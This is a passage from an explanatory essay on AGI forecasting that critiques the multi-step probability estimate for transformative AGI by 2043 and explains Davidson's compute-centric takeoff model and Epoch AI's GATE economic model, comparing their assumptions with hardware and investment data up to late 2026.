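Each of the last five probabilities is the chance that a particular kind of event does not delay transformative AGI beyond 2043. The 70% for wars, for example, includes cases where wars happen but don't cause such a delay, and the authors thought most wars would not.

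### The cost of one system and the supply of many

The lowest estimate, 16%, is for running cost. This step requires hardware and software together to beat the cost efficiency of 2023 computing, or the efficiency of the human brain, by at least a factor of 100,000. Christiano reads the paper as estimating that each firing of a synapse, a connection between nerve cells, is equivalent to one to ten million computer operations, which puts the whole brain at 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second.

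This implies that matching the brain would take roughly 100,000 to a million Nvidia H100s, which were among the leading AI chips in 2023 and perform about 10^15 operations per second each. If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the total cost is $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, or 10,000 to 100,000 times the target of $25.

Hardware could close much of this gap. If the price of computing halves every 1.7 years, as Epoch AI has measured for recent AI chips, it falls about 3,500-fold in twenty years. To close the larger gap, software would then have to be about 30 times as efficient as the brain. With Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years, the price falls only 256-fold, and software would have to be nearly 400 times as efficient as the brain.

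The estimate of the brain's computing power matters more than either of these rates. Cotra's central figure was about 10^15 operations per second, which is 1/100,000 of the lower end of the range above. If her figure is right, a single H100 would have had enough computing power in 2023, at a tenth of the target price, and only the algorithms would have been missing.

Christiano argued that experience already contradicted the high estimate. On that estimate, the part of the brain that handles vision would need far more computing than any AI project had ever used, yet programs matched people on many measurable visual tasks. Sanders answered that AI did not have to simulate neurons precisely and was already much better than people at some tasks, but he still expected early AGI to be expensive and uneven. His answer supports the view that efficient software is possible but gives little reason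 to put the chance of sufficiently cheap AI as low as 16%.

The step about chips and power concerns how many systems the world can run at once. A company might run one human-equivalent system for $25 an hour while the world lacked the chips to run a hundred million, and the shortage would push the price back up. If each system needs ten chips of the H100's size, a hundred million systems need a billion chips. At one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, they draw 1,000 gigawatts, close to a third of the world's average electricity generation. More efficient chips or software would reduce these numbers. A breakthrough that cut the computing per system a hundredfold would lower the running cost and reduce the number of chips needed from a billion to ten million.

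### How sensitive the product is

Multiplying ten probabilities of 60% gives about 0.6%. Ten of 80% give about 11%, and ten of 90% give about 35%. An overall probability of 50% requires an average of 93% per step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates have a geometric mean of 58%, so someone moderately more optimistic about every step gets an overall probability many times higher.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders regard this as a strength of the method. They argue that a total above 10% requires step probabilities that seem unreasonably high. People who give transformative AGI an even chance by 2043 must either defend such values or explain why some of the steps are unnecessary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still consider transformative AGI possible, and their estimate for 2100 is 41%.

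Some steps affect the result much more than others. If running costs were certain to fall far enough, the product would rise from 0.4% to 2.5%, whereas ruling out interference from depressions would leave it at about 0.4%. Even if the first five steps were all certain, the chance of avoiding derailment would limit the product to 38%.

### The objection to multiplying many steps

Yudkowsky had warned about this kind of estimate years earlier, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, because an author can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. One of his examples was "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom", in which the election forecaster Nate Silver split Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Giving each stage a 50% chance, Silver put Trump's overall chance at about 2%. Trump went on to win the nomination. That one result doesn't prove the 2%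 estimate wrong, but it is a reason to examine the method more closely.

The multiplication rule is correct, so any error must lie in the list of stages or in their probabilities. People hesitate to give a stage 98%, and small underestimates compound. If the true chance of each of ten stages is 90% and a forecaster says 80%, the result falls from 35% to 11%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this compounding, and its title refers to the opposite mistake, since listing more routes to an outcome can inflate an estimate. Someone who lists ten independent routes and gives each a 20% chance gets a total of 89%.

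Ignoring causes that the steps share creates a larger error. Suppose AI research is equally likely to go fast or slowly, and each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success if it goes fast and a 30% chance if it goes slowly. Each step on its own then has a 60% chance, and multiplying these gives a 0.6% chance that all ten succeed. The true probability is about 17%, because successes occur together in the fast case. A forecaster gets this answer by conditioning each step on the success of the earlier ones. Each success makes the fast case more likely, so the second step has a 75% chance, the third 84%, and later ones close to 90%.

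Against the charge that they simply multiplied independent guesses, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that they conditioned each estimate on the earlier steps. Sanders added that their unconditional probabilities for some steps were far lower, because they expected progress in AGI to accelerate the other steps. Jeff Kaufman gave the same defence when Yudkowsky criticised his estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. But a commenter on *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* doubted that anyone could properly condition some thirty events on all the ones before them. Doing so for ten events is easier, but still difficult.

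At least one estimate in the 2043 paper appears to fail this test. The paper bases much of the risk from war on the concentration of chip factories in Taiwan. But at that point in the list it already assumes that chip production has grown massively, and much of the new capacity would probably be elsewhere. When a critic raised this, one author agreed that the estimate might have relied too much on the present distribution of factories. Raising the estimate from 70% to 85% only moves the total to about 0.5%.

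Using correct conditional probabilities does not fix an estimate that includes unnecessary steps. Christiano compared the paper to someone asking whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average. Each quantity has a 50% chance of exceeding its own average, and multiplying these probabilities correctly gives a 3% chance that all five do. But the sum is above average half the time, because a high value of one quantity can make up for a low value of another.

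Hardware and software make up for each other in this way. Very efficient algorithms need fewer chips, and very capable AI can do useful work with worse robots. A delay caused by war matters less if everything else is early. This is the best objection to the paper because it applies even if the numbers were chosen carefully. Avoiding it requires defining each step relative to the others, for instance as "enough chips for whatever software exists by then". Christiano complained that he could not assign his own probabilities because the steps lacked such definitions.

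The list also leaves out events that would speed up progress. Another critic proposed an international race, an expensive AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that raises investment. If each has a 5% chance of putting the world on track, the total rises from 0.4% to just over 14%. If each has a 1% chance, the total is about 3%. One of the paper's authors agreed that including such events was reasonable and would give much higher numbers. The 5% figures are only illustrations, but even very unlikely accelerations can outweigh an estimate as low as 0.4%, so a headline of "less than 1%" is hard to defend.

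### Evidence up to late 2026

The evidence on running cost has changed the most. AI models now complete software tasks that take people hours, using far less computing than the high estimate for the brain would suggest. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs about 200 billion operations to produce it. At 50 tokens a second, it needs 10^13 operations per second, a ten-millionth of the lower figure for the brain. At $25 per million tokens, within the range that companies charged for leading models in late 2025, an hour of output costs $4.50. Reading long documents and making repeated attempts can raise that cost a lot.

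These numbers support Christiano's view for tasks that models can already do. They don't show that the step is complete, because nobody knows how much computing the remaining tasks require. Still, if the cost of a given workload keeps falling fourfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues calculate, even a system that now costs a thousand times too much would be affordable in five years. The 16% estimate now looks too low.

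The same progress makes the algorithm step more likely, but is weaker evidence about learning speed. Programming and mathematics resemble AlphaZero's situation because a computer can run the program or check the proof. Sanders expected AI to learn these quickly, but had doubts about jobs such as teaching children to swim, where practice is slow and mistakes are serious.

Robotics has advanced, though less decisively. By 2025, after more than fifteen years of development, Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities. That October, 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household humanoid robot, with remote human operators for chores it could not do alone. Spread over 10,000 hours of work, the purchase price is $2 an hour. Price may therefore be a smaller obstacle than Sanders feared, but a robot that still needs a human operator for some chores does not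 show that automated labour is cheap.

The rapid growth of chip capacity in 2026 makes the supply step more likely, while American opposition to data centres makes delay by regulation more plausible. Evidence about AI has little effect on the estimates for wars, pandemics and depressions. The chances of avoiding these events rise only because part of the period has passed. If the 30% risk from war was spread evenly over twenty years, the chance of avoiding it from now until 2043 is about 75% instead of 70%.

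Even if the steps for algorithms, learning and running cost were all certain, the paper's other seven estimates would give only 10%. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about robots, factories and power stations, and whether AI can speed up their development. Sanders thought he and Christiano disagreed most about how fast AI would improve itself. If AI takes over much of research and engineering, it could bring several steps forward together, and their conditional probabilities should be much higher. If factories and real-world trials continue to take years, the paper's lower numbers remain plausible for its strict definition of transformative AI, even in a world where AI does most office work.

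## Davidson's model of AI speeding up research on chips and algorithms

AI that does part of the world's work could also do part of the research on chips and algorithms, and so speed up its own development. Cotra's 2020 model left this feedback out. Davidson added it to her framework in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). His median estimate was that it would take about three years to go from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them.

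Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that a person could do remotely or does with the brain. For example, diagnosing a leak is a cognitive part of a plumber's job, but tightening the pipe is not. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. AI could "readily" automate a task if companies could profitably adapt their work to use the AI within a year and had enough computing power to replace everyone doing the task. Automating 20% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can do all cognitive tasks, which is less demanding than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition because it leaves out physical labour.

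If this interval is short, governments and companies have little time to respond to signs of danger, and competitors have less time to catch up with the leader.

### Investment buys chips

Davidson measures the largest training run in FLOP with 2020 algorithms:

E = S × H × M

E is the effective compute in the run, and M is the money spent on it. H is hardware price-performance, in FLOP per dollar. S is algorithmic efficiency relative to 2020.

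Spending on the largest training run equals the world's spending on computing multiplied by the share that goes to that run. Davidson assumes that both grow faster once investors and governments "wake up" to AI's economic value, which he assumes happens when AI can automate about 6% of tasks. He expects world spending to double about every three years from then on. This is a rough average based on the revenue growth of the chip manufacturer TSMC, the growth of countries' munitions production in the Second World War, and the time it takes to build a chip factory.

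The share of the world's computing used by the largest training run can grow much faster, but only for a while. Davidson estimated in 2022 that the largest run could realistically use about a tenth of the world's computing in a year. The largest public run at the time used less than a thousandth of that amount. He expected most of this room for growth to disappear by 2030, leaving room for a further 10-fold to 100-fold increase. After the wake-up, the share roughly doubles each year until it reaches the limit.

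Davidson added expected improvements in chips and algorithms, and calculated that human investment alone would at first increase effective compute about fivefold a year. The increase would fall to about 2.5-fold a year once the share stopped growing.

### Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do

In the model, AI can do a task once the largest training run passes that task's threshold of effective compute. In Davidson's best-guess case, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks at 10^32 FLOP and all of them at 10^36. He calls the ratio between these two amounts the effective FLOP gap. It is 10,000 in this case, but he thought anything from 10 to 100 million was plausible.

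Davidson's evidence supports different estimates of the gap. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. He guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them, which implies about 100,000 times as much training compute.

The gap looks much smaller when estimated from human brains. Studies of brain volume imply that a 10% larger brain adds about five IQ points, so a brain ten times the size would add about 120. If a model ten times the size needs 100 times as much training compute, a 100-fold increase in compute might be enough to close the gap. But this comparison doesn't account for how uneven AI's abilities are. Davidson points out that a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head.

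Practical difficulties also narrow the gap. An AI system that can write a presentation from a carefully formatted plan saves little work if someone first has to produce the plan. Companies may therefore automate few jobs until AI can do nearly all of the work in them, and then automate many jobs at almost the same time. Cotra's horizon length could instead widen the gap. If AI can learn the first 20% of tasks from quick feedback but needs months of experience for each lesson in the hardest ones, the gap is more than a factor of 100,000.

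AI also needs enough computing power to run, but this rarely delays automation in the model because training takes so much more. A commenter on *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's forum post about the model, noted that with the default settings, training an AGI takes about ten trillion times as much computing power as running one for a working year.

### Automated tasks add research labour

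When AI takes over some research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest. The remaining tasks can still hold up the whole project, since a thousand finished programs are of little use if nobody has decided which one to test. Davidson represents this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which economists use to combine inputs that can only partly replace one another. When all tasks are equally important, its standard form is

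I = [(1 − f) × (L ÷ (1 − f))^ρ + f × (C ÷ f)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here, I is the total research input per year and f is the share of tasks that AI performs. L is human research labour and C is AI labour, measured by how many people it would take to do the same work. L ÷ (1 − f) is the amount of human work on each task left to people, and C ÷ f is the amount of AI work on each automated task. ρ determines how easily work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. At ρ = 1 any task can replace any other, and as ρ becomes more negative, the slowest task matters more. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67.

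The table shows how much automation increases research input if the number of human researchers stays the same. The lower figures assume that AI does only as much work on each task as people now do on theirs. The upper figures assume unlimited AI labour.

| Share of tasks automated | Lowest increase | Highest increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 2-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 64-fold |

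With half the tasks automated, even an infinite number of AI researchers would increase research input only eightfold. Automating the last few tasks is therefore very valuable, and research speeds up most towards the end of the interval.

According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary, the model uses three functions of this kind: one for hardware research, one for software research and one for the production of goods and services. AI labour therefore also increases world output, which increases spending on chips.

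AI labour cannot supply some of the inputs to research. Hardware researchers need laboratories and test equipment, and software researchers need computing power for their experiments. Davidson guessed that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would speed up hardware research by at most about 100-fold. There is a separate dispute over how much a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow software research.

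### Research improves chips and algorithms

Davidson uses the same equation for both kinds of research. If A is the level of technology, either H for chips or S for algorithms, then

growth rate of A = r × I ÷ R

R is all the research input so far, and r is the number of times the technology doubles when R doubles. Because A grows in proportion to R^r, the equation is equivalent to

growth rate of A = k × I × A^(−1/r)

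where k is a constant. Progress speeds up with more research input but slows down as the technology advances, because the easier discoveries come first. Constant research input therefore leads to slower and slower growth.

In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimated r from past data. Between 2006 and 2022, the price-performance of GPUs grew 28% a year while cumulative spending on chip research grew 5.4% a year, so r was about 5.2. At that value, each doubling of price-performance takes 14% more research than the one before. He assumed that r would fall towards zero as chips approached physical limits.

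For software, Davidson divided the 52% yearly improvement in Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study by an estimated 20% yearly growth in computer-vision research, which gave about 2.5. He then halved this to 1.25, for the same reason Cotra had lowered her estimate of algorithmic progress. With this value, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 74% more research than the previous one.

Davidson also included a penalty for working in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the progress made in a year, because some duplicate each other's work or wait for the same results.

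### Why chips improve more slowly than algorithms

A company can install a better algorithm on all its existing chips at once, but a better chip design only improves the chips that factories make afterwards. In one of his estimates, Davidson assumed that the world's stock of chips was about twice a year's production. Suppose that factories switch to a chip twice as fast, make the same number, and no old chips wear out. After a year, the world has a third more computing power than it would have had with the old design (four units instead of three, where one unit is a year's production of the old chips). Doubling the efficiency of algorithms would have doubled the effective compute of every chip.

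Chip factories also take two to five years to build, according to estimates Davidson found, and smaller transistors may require new manufacturing equipment as well. Before that, engineers have to design the chip and test materials and prototypes. The model tracks the stock of chips separately from yearly production, and users can add a delay between finishing a design and manufacturing it.

The research equation causes a further delay because R, cumulative research, includes decades of earlier work. Spending on chip research was growing about 5% a year, and Davidson expected this to rise to 17% after the wake-up. Growth in cumulative research would then take about eight years to reach 10% a year. At that point, price-performance would double about every 16 months instead of every three years, still slower than its eventual pace of every nine months. The delay matters much less for software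 research, because Davidson expected its yearly growth to rise only from 20% to 25%.

Davidson thought this hardware forecast might be too slow, since governments and companies could double research spending in one step instead of raising it gradually. But more money would not remove the construction delay. Even if AI researchers designed better chips every month, a factory would still need time to produce each design in quantity.

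### One simulated run

In 2022 the largest public training run used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. In Davidson's best-guess simulation, effective compute reaches 10^32 FLOP in about 2039, when AI automates 20% of cognitive tasks, and 10^36 FLOP in 2044, when it automates all of them.

In the simulation, the last 10,000-fold increase takes about five years with AI's help, an average of 6.3-fold a year. If human investment were the only cause of growth, it would take about 12 years, an average of 2.2-fold a year.

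A simplified calculation shows where this speedup comes from. Suppose AI has automated half of software research and does ten times as much work on each of its tasks as people do on each of theirs. In the CES function, this increases research input 4.6-fold. If cumulative research was growing 25% a year, it now grows about 115% a year. With r = 1.25, algorithmic efficiency grows about 144% a year, so it doubles in about six months instead of a little over two years. This growth slows unless research input keeps rising, because the same input adds a smaller percentage as cumulative research grows. But better algorithms let companies train more capable AI and run more copies of it on the same chips, which increases research input again. The calculation leaves out the experiments that researchers would have to run, so the real gain would be smaller.

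Davidson also ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. The next table gives the median doubling times at several points before full automation. Each column has its own median, so a row doesn't describe a single run.

| Years before full automation | Chip price-performance doubles every | Algorithmic efficiency doubles every | World output doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21 years |
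| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

Ten years before full automation, progress looks much as it did in the early 2020s. Most of the acceleration happens in the last two or three years. The price-performance figures in the second column are for new chips, and the total stock of chips improves more slowly. Davidson considered the growth rates for world output too high because the model assumes that companies use AI as soon as it is ready.

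### How long the interval lasts

Of the 10,000 runs, those that reached full automation by 2100 took a median of 2.9 years to go from 20% to 100% automation. A tenth of them took less than 0.8 years and another tenth took more than 12.5. The median is shorter than the five years in the best-guess run partly because in some runs AI automates research much sooner than the rest of the economy. The runs also had a smaller median gap, a factor of about 2,000, because Davidson discarded combinations of inputs that implied AI was already automating more of the economy than it really was.

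Davidson's model gave a median date of 2043 for full automation, ten years earlier than Cotra's model, even though he took the compute requirement from her distribution. In the best-guess case, he attributed about six years of the difference to help from AI before AGI and about two to faster growth in spending.

The compute needed to train AGI affects the interval between 20% and full automation more than any other input. If AGI needs relatively little compute, the compute gap between those two points can't be very large, and the largest training run will still use a small share of the world's chips when AI reaches 20% of tasks. One company could then cross much of the gap at once by buying most of a year's chip production. When Davidson reduced the median requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, the median interval fell to 1.7 years and full automation came around 2034.

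Davidson ranked the size of the gap second, followed by the penalty for working in parallel and the value of r for software. Below these he ranked how much easier research is to automate than other work, how much the remaining human tasks slow research, and how far AI systems can make up for less training by spending longer on a problem.

If AGI's requirement stays the same, a larger gap lengthens the interval but makes AGI arrive earlier. Suppose AGI requires 10^36 FLOP. With a larger gap, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^30 FLOP instead of 10^32, so it starts to speed up research sooner. A long interval with capable but incomplete AI is therefore not a reason to expect AGI to arrive late.

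The result also shows that gradual progress can be fast. None of the 10,000 runs contains a sudden breakthrough, yet half of those that reach full automation cross the interval in under three years. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down.

### Objections and Davidson's replies

Davidson assumes that effective compute alone determines what AI can do, so Yudkowsky's objection to Cotra applies here too. A new method could bring a sudden jump in ability. Davidson replied that he found the specific arguments for sudden jumps unconvincing, but he put the chance of a large one near human level at about 6%. To allow for this, he raised his probability of an interval shorter than a year by about ten percentage points.

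The single scale also fixes the order in which AI learns tasks. In practice, companies can change the order by collecting data and building tests for the work they care about most, such as programming. Davidson partly allowed for this by assuming research is easier to automate than other work, so that AI might do 40% of research tasks by the time it can do 20% of all tasks. This was sensible, since programming has turned out to be one of AI's strengths. Nobody can directly measure the share of cognitive tasks AI could automate, so the model's main result is hard to check. Davidson admitted that such measures were "at some risk of involving made-up concepts".

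Many of the inputs are guesses. Davidson described his investment estimates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". To address this, he varied the inputs across wide ranges and showed how much each one affected the result, but the 10,000 runs can't correct a mistake in the ranges themselves. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a public website where users can enter their own values, which makes disagreements easier to locate.

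Davidson, like Cotra, underestimated algorithmic progress, so at least one of his central values was far too low. He had acknowledged that using r = 2.5, the value the AlexNet data suggested, would bring AGI about three years closer and shorten the interval.

Davidson expected the world's spending on all computing to grow by 25% a year after the wake-up. Investment in AI hardware has also grown much faster than that, partly because AI companies took over factory capacity from other customers. If training runs use up that capacity early, AGI may come sooner, but the final interval may be longer because there will be less room for a sudden increase.

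The model has no limit on training data or on the simulated environments in which AI systems practise. Davidson agreed that this was a gap and said it could change the result in either direction, depending on how quickly companies could produce more of both. Rising investment and automation would help with data as they do with compute. But high-quality data was not already doubling every one to three years, so it might well become the slower input. He lengthened his estimates by about 30% to account for data gathering and other frictions.

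Critics could also object that companies need time to adopt AI and workers need time to move to new tasks. Davidson expected shorter delays in AI research and chip production than elsewhere, because these industries face fewer regulations and don't have to win over a distrustful public. This is a good defence of the feedback from AI to research, but a weaker defence of his figures for world output.

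The history of board games is evidence for a slower transition. In chess, Go and checkers, AI took decades to get from the level of a weak human player to that of the best, so it would be surprising if AI crossed the human range in most paid work in less than ten years. Davidson answered that the relevant range starts with people good enough to be paid, and that in Go this range is less than half as wide. Game programs also received less investment and could not help improve themselves. He still thought the question needed much more study, and his own probability distribution was wider than the model's, with a median of three years but a 10% chance of more than twenty.

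Davidson set the growth of investment by hand, so companies in his model spend more after the wake-up whether or not the returns justify it. He called this assumption "hacky". Epoch AI's later GATE model instead calculates how much investment would pay off.

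## The GATE model and the limits on how much hardware gets built

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) simulates an economy in which investors know how much automation each dollar will bring. The name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, and "endogenous" means that the model itself determines how much the world invests. With the default settings, the world spends between a fifth and a quarter of its output on AI in the simulation's first year. By comparison, the five largest American spenders on computing together invested about 0.6% of world output in 2026.

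### An economy with one decision-maker

GATE has a single decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner. Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, AI chips, research on chips, research on algorithms, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The aim is to maximise

∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person, n is population growth and t is time in years. β is the discount rate, 5% a year by default, which makes later consumption count for less. η, set at 1.45, determines how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When a person's consumption doubles, another dollar is worth 37% as much to them.

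The planner therefore gives up a dollar of consumption now if investing it brings enough extra consumption later. A computer starts with a guess for 160 years of decisions and improves it step by step until further changes no longer help. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, pointed out that competitive markets would reach the same result if they were sufficiently complete, meaning that people could trade and insure against every future outcome, and if inventors received the full benefit of their research.

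### From a dollar to effective compute

At the start of 2025, a dollar buys chips that can perform 10^18 operations a year, based on an Nvidia H100 at about $40,000. This holds only if buyers are in no hurry. In GATE, the cost of new chips rises steeply with the speed of expansion:

cost = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1]

Q is the existing stock of computing power, H is the computing power a dollar buys, and x is the computing power added in a year as a share of the existing stock. The default values are a = 2 years and χ = 4. The table shows the resulting average price.

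| Computing power added in a year, as a share of the stock | Average price, relative to an unhurried purchase |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 30% | 2.3 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times |

The stock also loses 30% of its computing power each year. Erdil and colleagues took this rate from the Titan supercomputer, whose GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. The economy therefore has to pay the price in the second row just to keep the stock from shrinking.

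Research improves both chips and algorithms. If A is the efficiency of either one and R is yearly research spending, then

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−φ) × R^λ × Λ

θ is a constant that matches the model to growth in 2025. With the default λ of 0.14, doubling research spending raises the growth rate by only 10%. φ measures how much harder research becomes as the technology improves. To keep growth steady while efficiency doubles, spending has to rise by 46% for chips and almost fivefold for algorithms.

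Λ starts at 1 and falls to zero as the technology approaches its limit. For chips, the default limit is 100,000 times the efficiency of 2025. For algorithms, the paper gives a limit of 10,000 times in its table of parameters but 100,000 times in the explanation. Erdil and colleagues call this parameter highly speculative.

GATE multiplies the whole stock of computing power by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. As in Davidson's model, better chip designs improve only new chips.

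### From effective compute to digital workers

The planner divides effective compute between training AI and running it (inference). Running AI for longer can make up for less training. By default, using 100 times as much compute for inference makes up for a tenfold smaller training run. Inference compute can be increased at most 100,000-fold, which is worth about as much as a 316-fold larger training run.

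The share of tasks that AI can do depends on C, the effective compute of the largest training run after this adjustment:

share = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C₀) ÷ (log C₁ − log C₀)

In GATE, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. The share begins to rise when the largest training run reaches C₀, about 10^30.5 FLOP, and hits 100% at C₁, 10^36.5 FLOP, a figure from Cotra's report on biological anchors. In between, each tenfold increase automates another 15% of tasks. The largest training run at the start is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 1.6 × 10^28 after the adjustment for inference, and the adjusted figure has to grow roughly 200-fold before AI can do any new tasks.

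Erdil and colleagues then convert computing into "digital workers", each of which does as much of a task as one person. A digital worker needs 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task, an estimate based on reading printed characters, and 10^24 for the hardest, somewhat more than their estimate for the human brain. A dollar's worth of 2025 chips at the unhurried price could run a thousand digital workers on the easiest task, but only a millionth of one on the hardest. If chips and algorithms each became ten times as efficient, the chips for one worker on the hardest task would cost $10,000 instead of $1 million.

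AI can still do tasks slightly beyond the reach of the largest training run, but doing them takes more computing. If a task needs a training run ten times larger, a digital worker requires 100 times as much computing to do it.

### From digital workers to output

GATE combines human and digital work with the same kind of CES function that Davidson used. The default ρ is −0.65, so tasks replace one another slightly less easily than with Davidson's −0.5. World output is

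Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

where W is the combined labour input, K is ordinary capital and A is the level of all other technology, which stays constant.

Suppose AI provides unlimited labour for 30% of tasks and people move to the other 70%. Compared with an economy without automation, W rises 2.5-fold, and output rises 1.8-fold if capital stays the same. If this happens over three years, output grows by about 22% a year. This growth would stop if automation stopped at 30%. Once AI can do every task, the economy can keep adding labour by building computers, much as it adds capital by building machines.

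Even at ρ = −5, the strongest bottleneck in GATE's range, the same automation raises W 1.5-fold. Nearly all of the increase comes from people moving to the remaining tasks, which alone gives each of those tasks 43% more labour.

### Default results

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, put the first year's spending on AI at 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion. Three months later, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) put spending for 2025 at about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. In that paper's default run, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, compared with a historical average of about 3% a year. Growth can exceed 20% once AI can do 30% of tasks, but growth above 30% requires AI that can do 50 to 70% of them.

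Such large investments pay off in the model because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. Ignoring running costs, an investment of $25 trillion, or six months of those earnings, would roughly pay for itself if it brought full automation forward by six months.

Potlogea and Ho considered 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and tried three changes that make the model's forecasts more conservative. One makes the planner undervalue research, because companies capture only part of its benefits. Another adds a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. The third prevents people from changing jobs when AI takes over their tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it exceeds 30% around full automation.

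The results also depend on how much computation full automation requires. If it requires 10^33 FLOP, the lowest value in GATE's range, the largest training run has to grow only about sixfold before AI can do more tasks. If it requires 10^41 FLOP, the highest value, the largest training run has to grow more than 20,000-fold. Epoch AI does not present any of these simulations as its own forecast and warns that the numbers are much less reliable than the general pattern.

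### What GATE leaves out

Some of GATE's omissions make its simulated growth too fast. GATE does not model shortages of training data, competition between companies, or robots, although much work is physical. *On Not Feeling the AGI*, a 2025 blog post, objected that it also ignores regulatory, legal and social obstacles. A commenter on the post added that the simulated economy in effect produces only one consumer good. In a real economy, people who can buy unlimited software may still want nursing and childcare, and slow progress in those services would hold back growth in the value of output. The GATE paper acknowledges that its treatment of demand leaves out such preferences.

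Other omissions make growth too slow. GATE excludes all technological progress outside AI, so AI never discovers a better battery or drug. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also reviewed the paper, thought it showed better than earlier models how revenue from automation pays for new chip factories. But he considered its assumptions about AI research "fatal", because they effectively ignored AIs that do research faster or better than people. He also noted that the model doesn't track how much computing goes to experiments.

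### Does the planner foresee too much?

The planner knows the automation formula in advance, including how much computing would automate every task. Nobody knew this in 2025. When Potlogea and Ho combined the 50% chance of a halt at 30% with the change that undervalues research, first-year investment fell only from 24% to about 15% of world output.

This test understates the effect of uncertainty. The planner still knows exactly how much computing is needed to automate each of the first 30% of tasks, and the only alternative to full automation is a permanent halt. Real investors also have to consider that full automation might need a thousand times more computing than expected. In that case revenue could arrive years late, and a company that had borrowed to buy chips could go bankrupt before then. Potlogea and Ho suggest further reasons for caution, including future taxes on AI profits and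 the cost of automating physical work. They could not tell which of these explained most of the gap.

The planner can also move a quarter of world output from consumption and other investment to AI, without borrowing, whenever this would make people better off in the long run. Real companies would have to persuade savers to lend them that money against profits from systems that don't exist yet. Golub's condition of complete markets therefore fails for the financing of AI investment, where it matters most, and GATE's investment path is better read as an estimate of what AI might be worth than as a forecast of what companies will spend.

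### Does the economy adjust too quickly?

In GATE, spending can jump in a single year, but the number of chips grows much less. By default, the initial stock of chips can perform 10^28 operations a year. Spending the starting amount of $200 billion on chips adds about 1.3 times the initial capacity in a year. Spending $25 trillion adds about 5.4 times the initial capacity, so 125 times the money buys only about four times the chips. The stock would then be about six times as large after a year, whereas the capacity of the world's real AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

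Golub called the assumptions about adjustment costs controversial, and recent experience suggests that the default costs are too high. In GATE, an economy that more than doubles its stock of hardware in a year has to pay over ten times the price it would pay if it built slowly. Real AI companies more than doubled their stock in a year while the price of computing kept falling, partly because of a one-off switch of GPU production from video games to AI.

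The more serious problem is that GATE has no construction delay. Erdil and colleagues cite a study of 635 chip factories, which found that production began 1.6 to 2.2 years after construction started. In GATE, a high enough price brings in more chips the same year, but real companies have to wait for a new factory to be finished before they can buy its chips, however much they offer.

### Comparison with the hardware record

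The table compares GATE's starting values with the measurements available by late 2026.

| Quantity | GATE at the start | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in computing per dollar | 27.5% | about 50% |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 70% | about 200% |
| Yearly growth in AI computing capacity | about sixfold, if all AI investment goes on chips | 2.6-fold |
| AI investment as a share of world output | 20 to 24% | about 0.6% |

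The last measured figure is the five companies' spending, 2.3% of US output, restated as a share of world output. It leaves out other companies, but even a figure three times as high would be far below GATE's. The default settings therefore make technology improve too slowly and the world invest far too much. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* lists calibrating the model with real-world data as a next step.

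Current growth in chip supply would be hard to sustain even if investors became as willing to invest as GATE's planner. If the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be about 9,500 times higher after ten years. If price-performance kept improving by 50% a year, each dollar would buy about 58 times as much computing power by then, so spending would have to rise about 165-fold.

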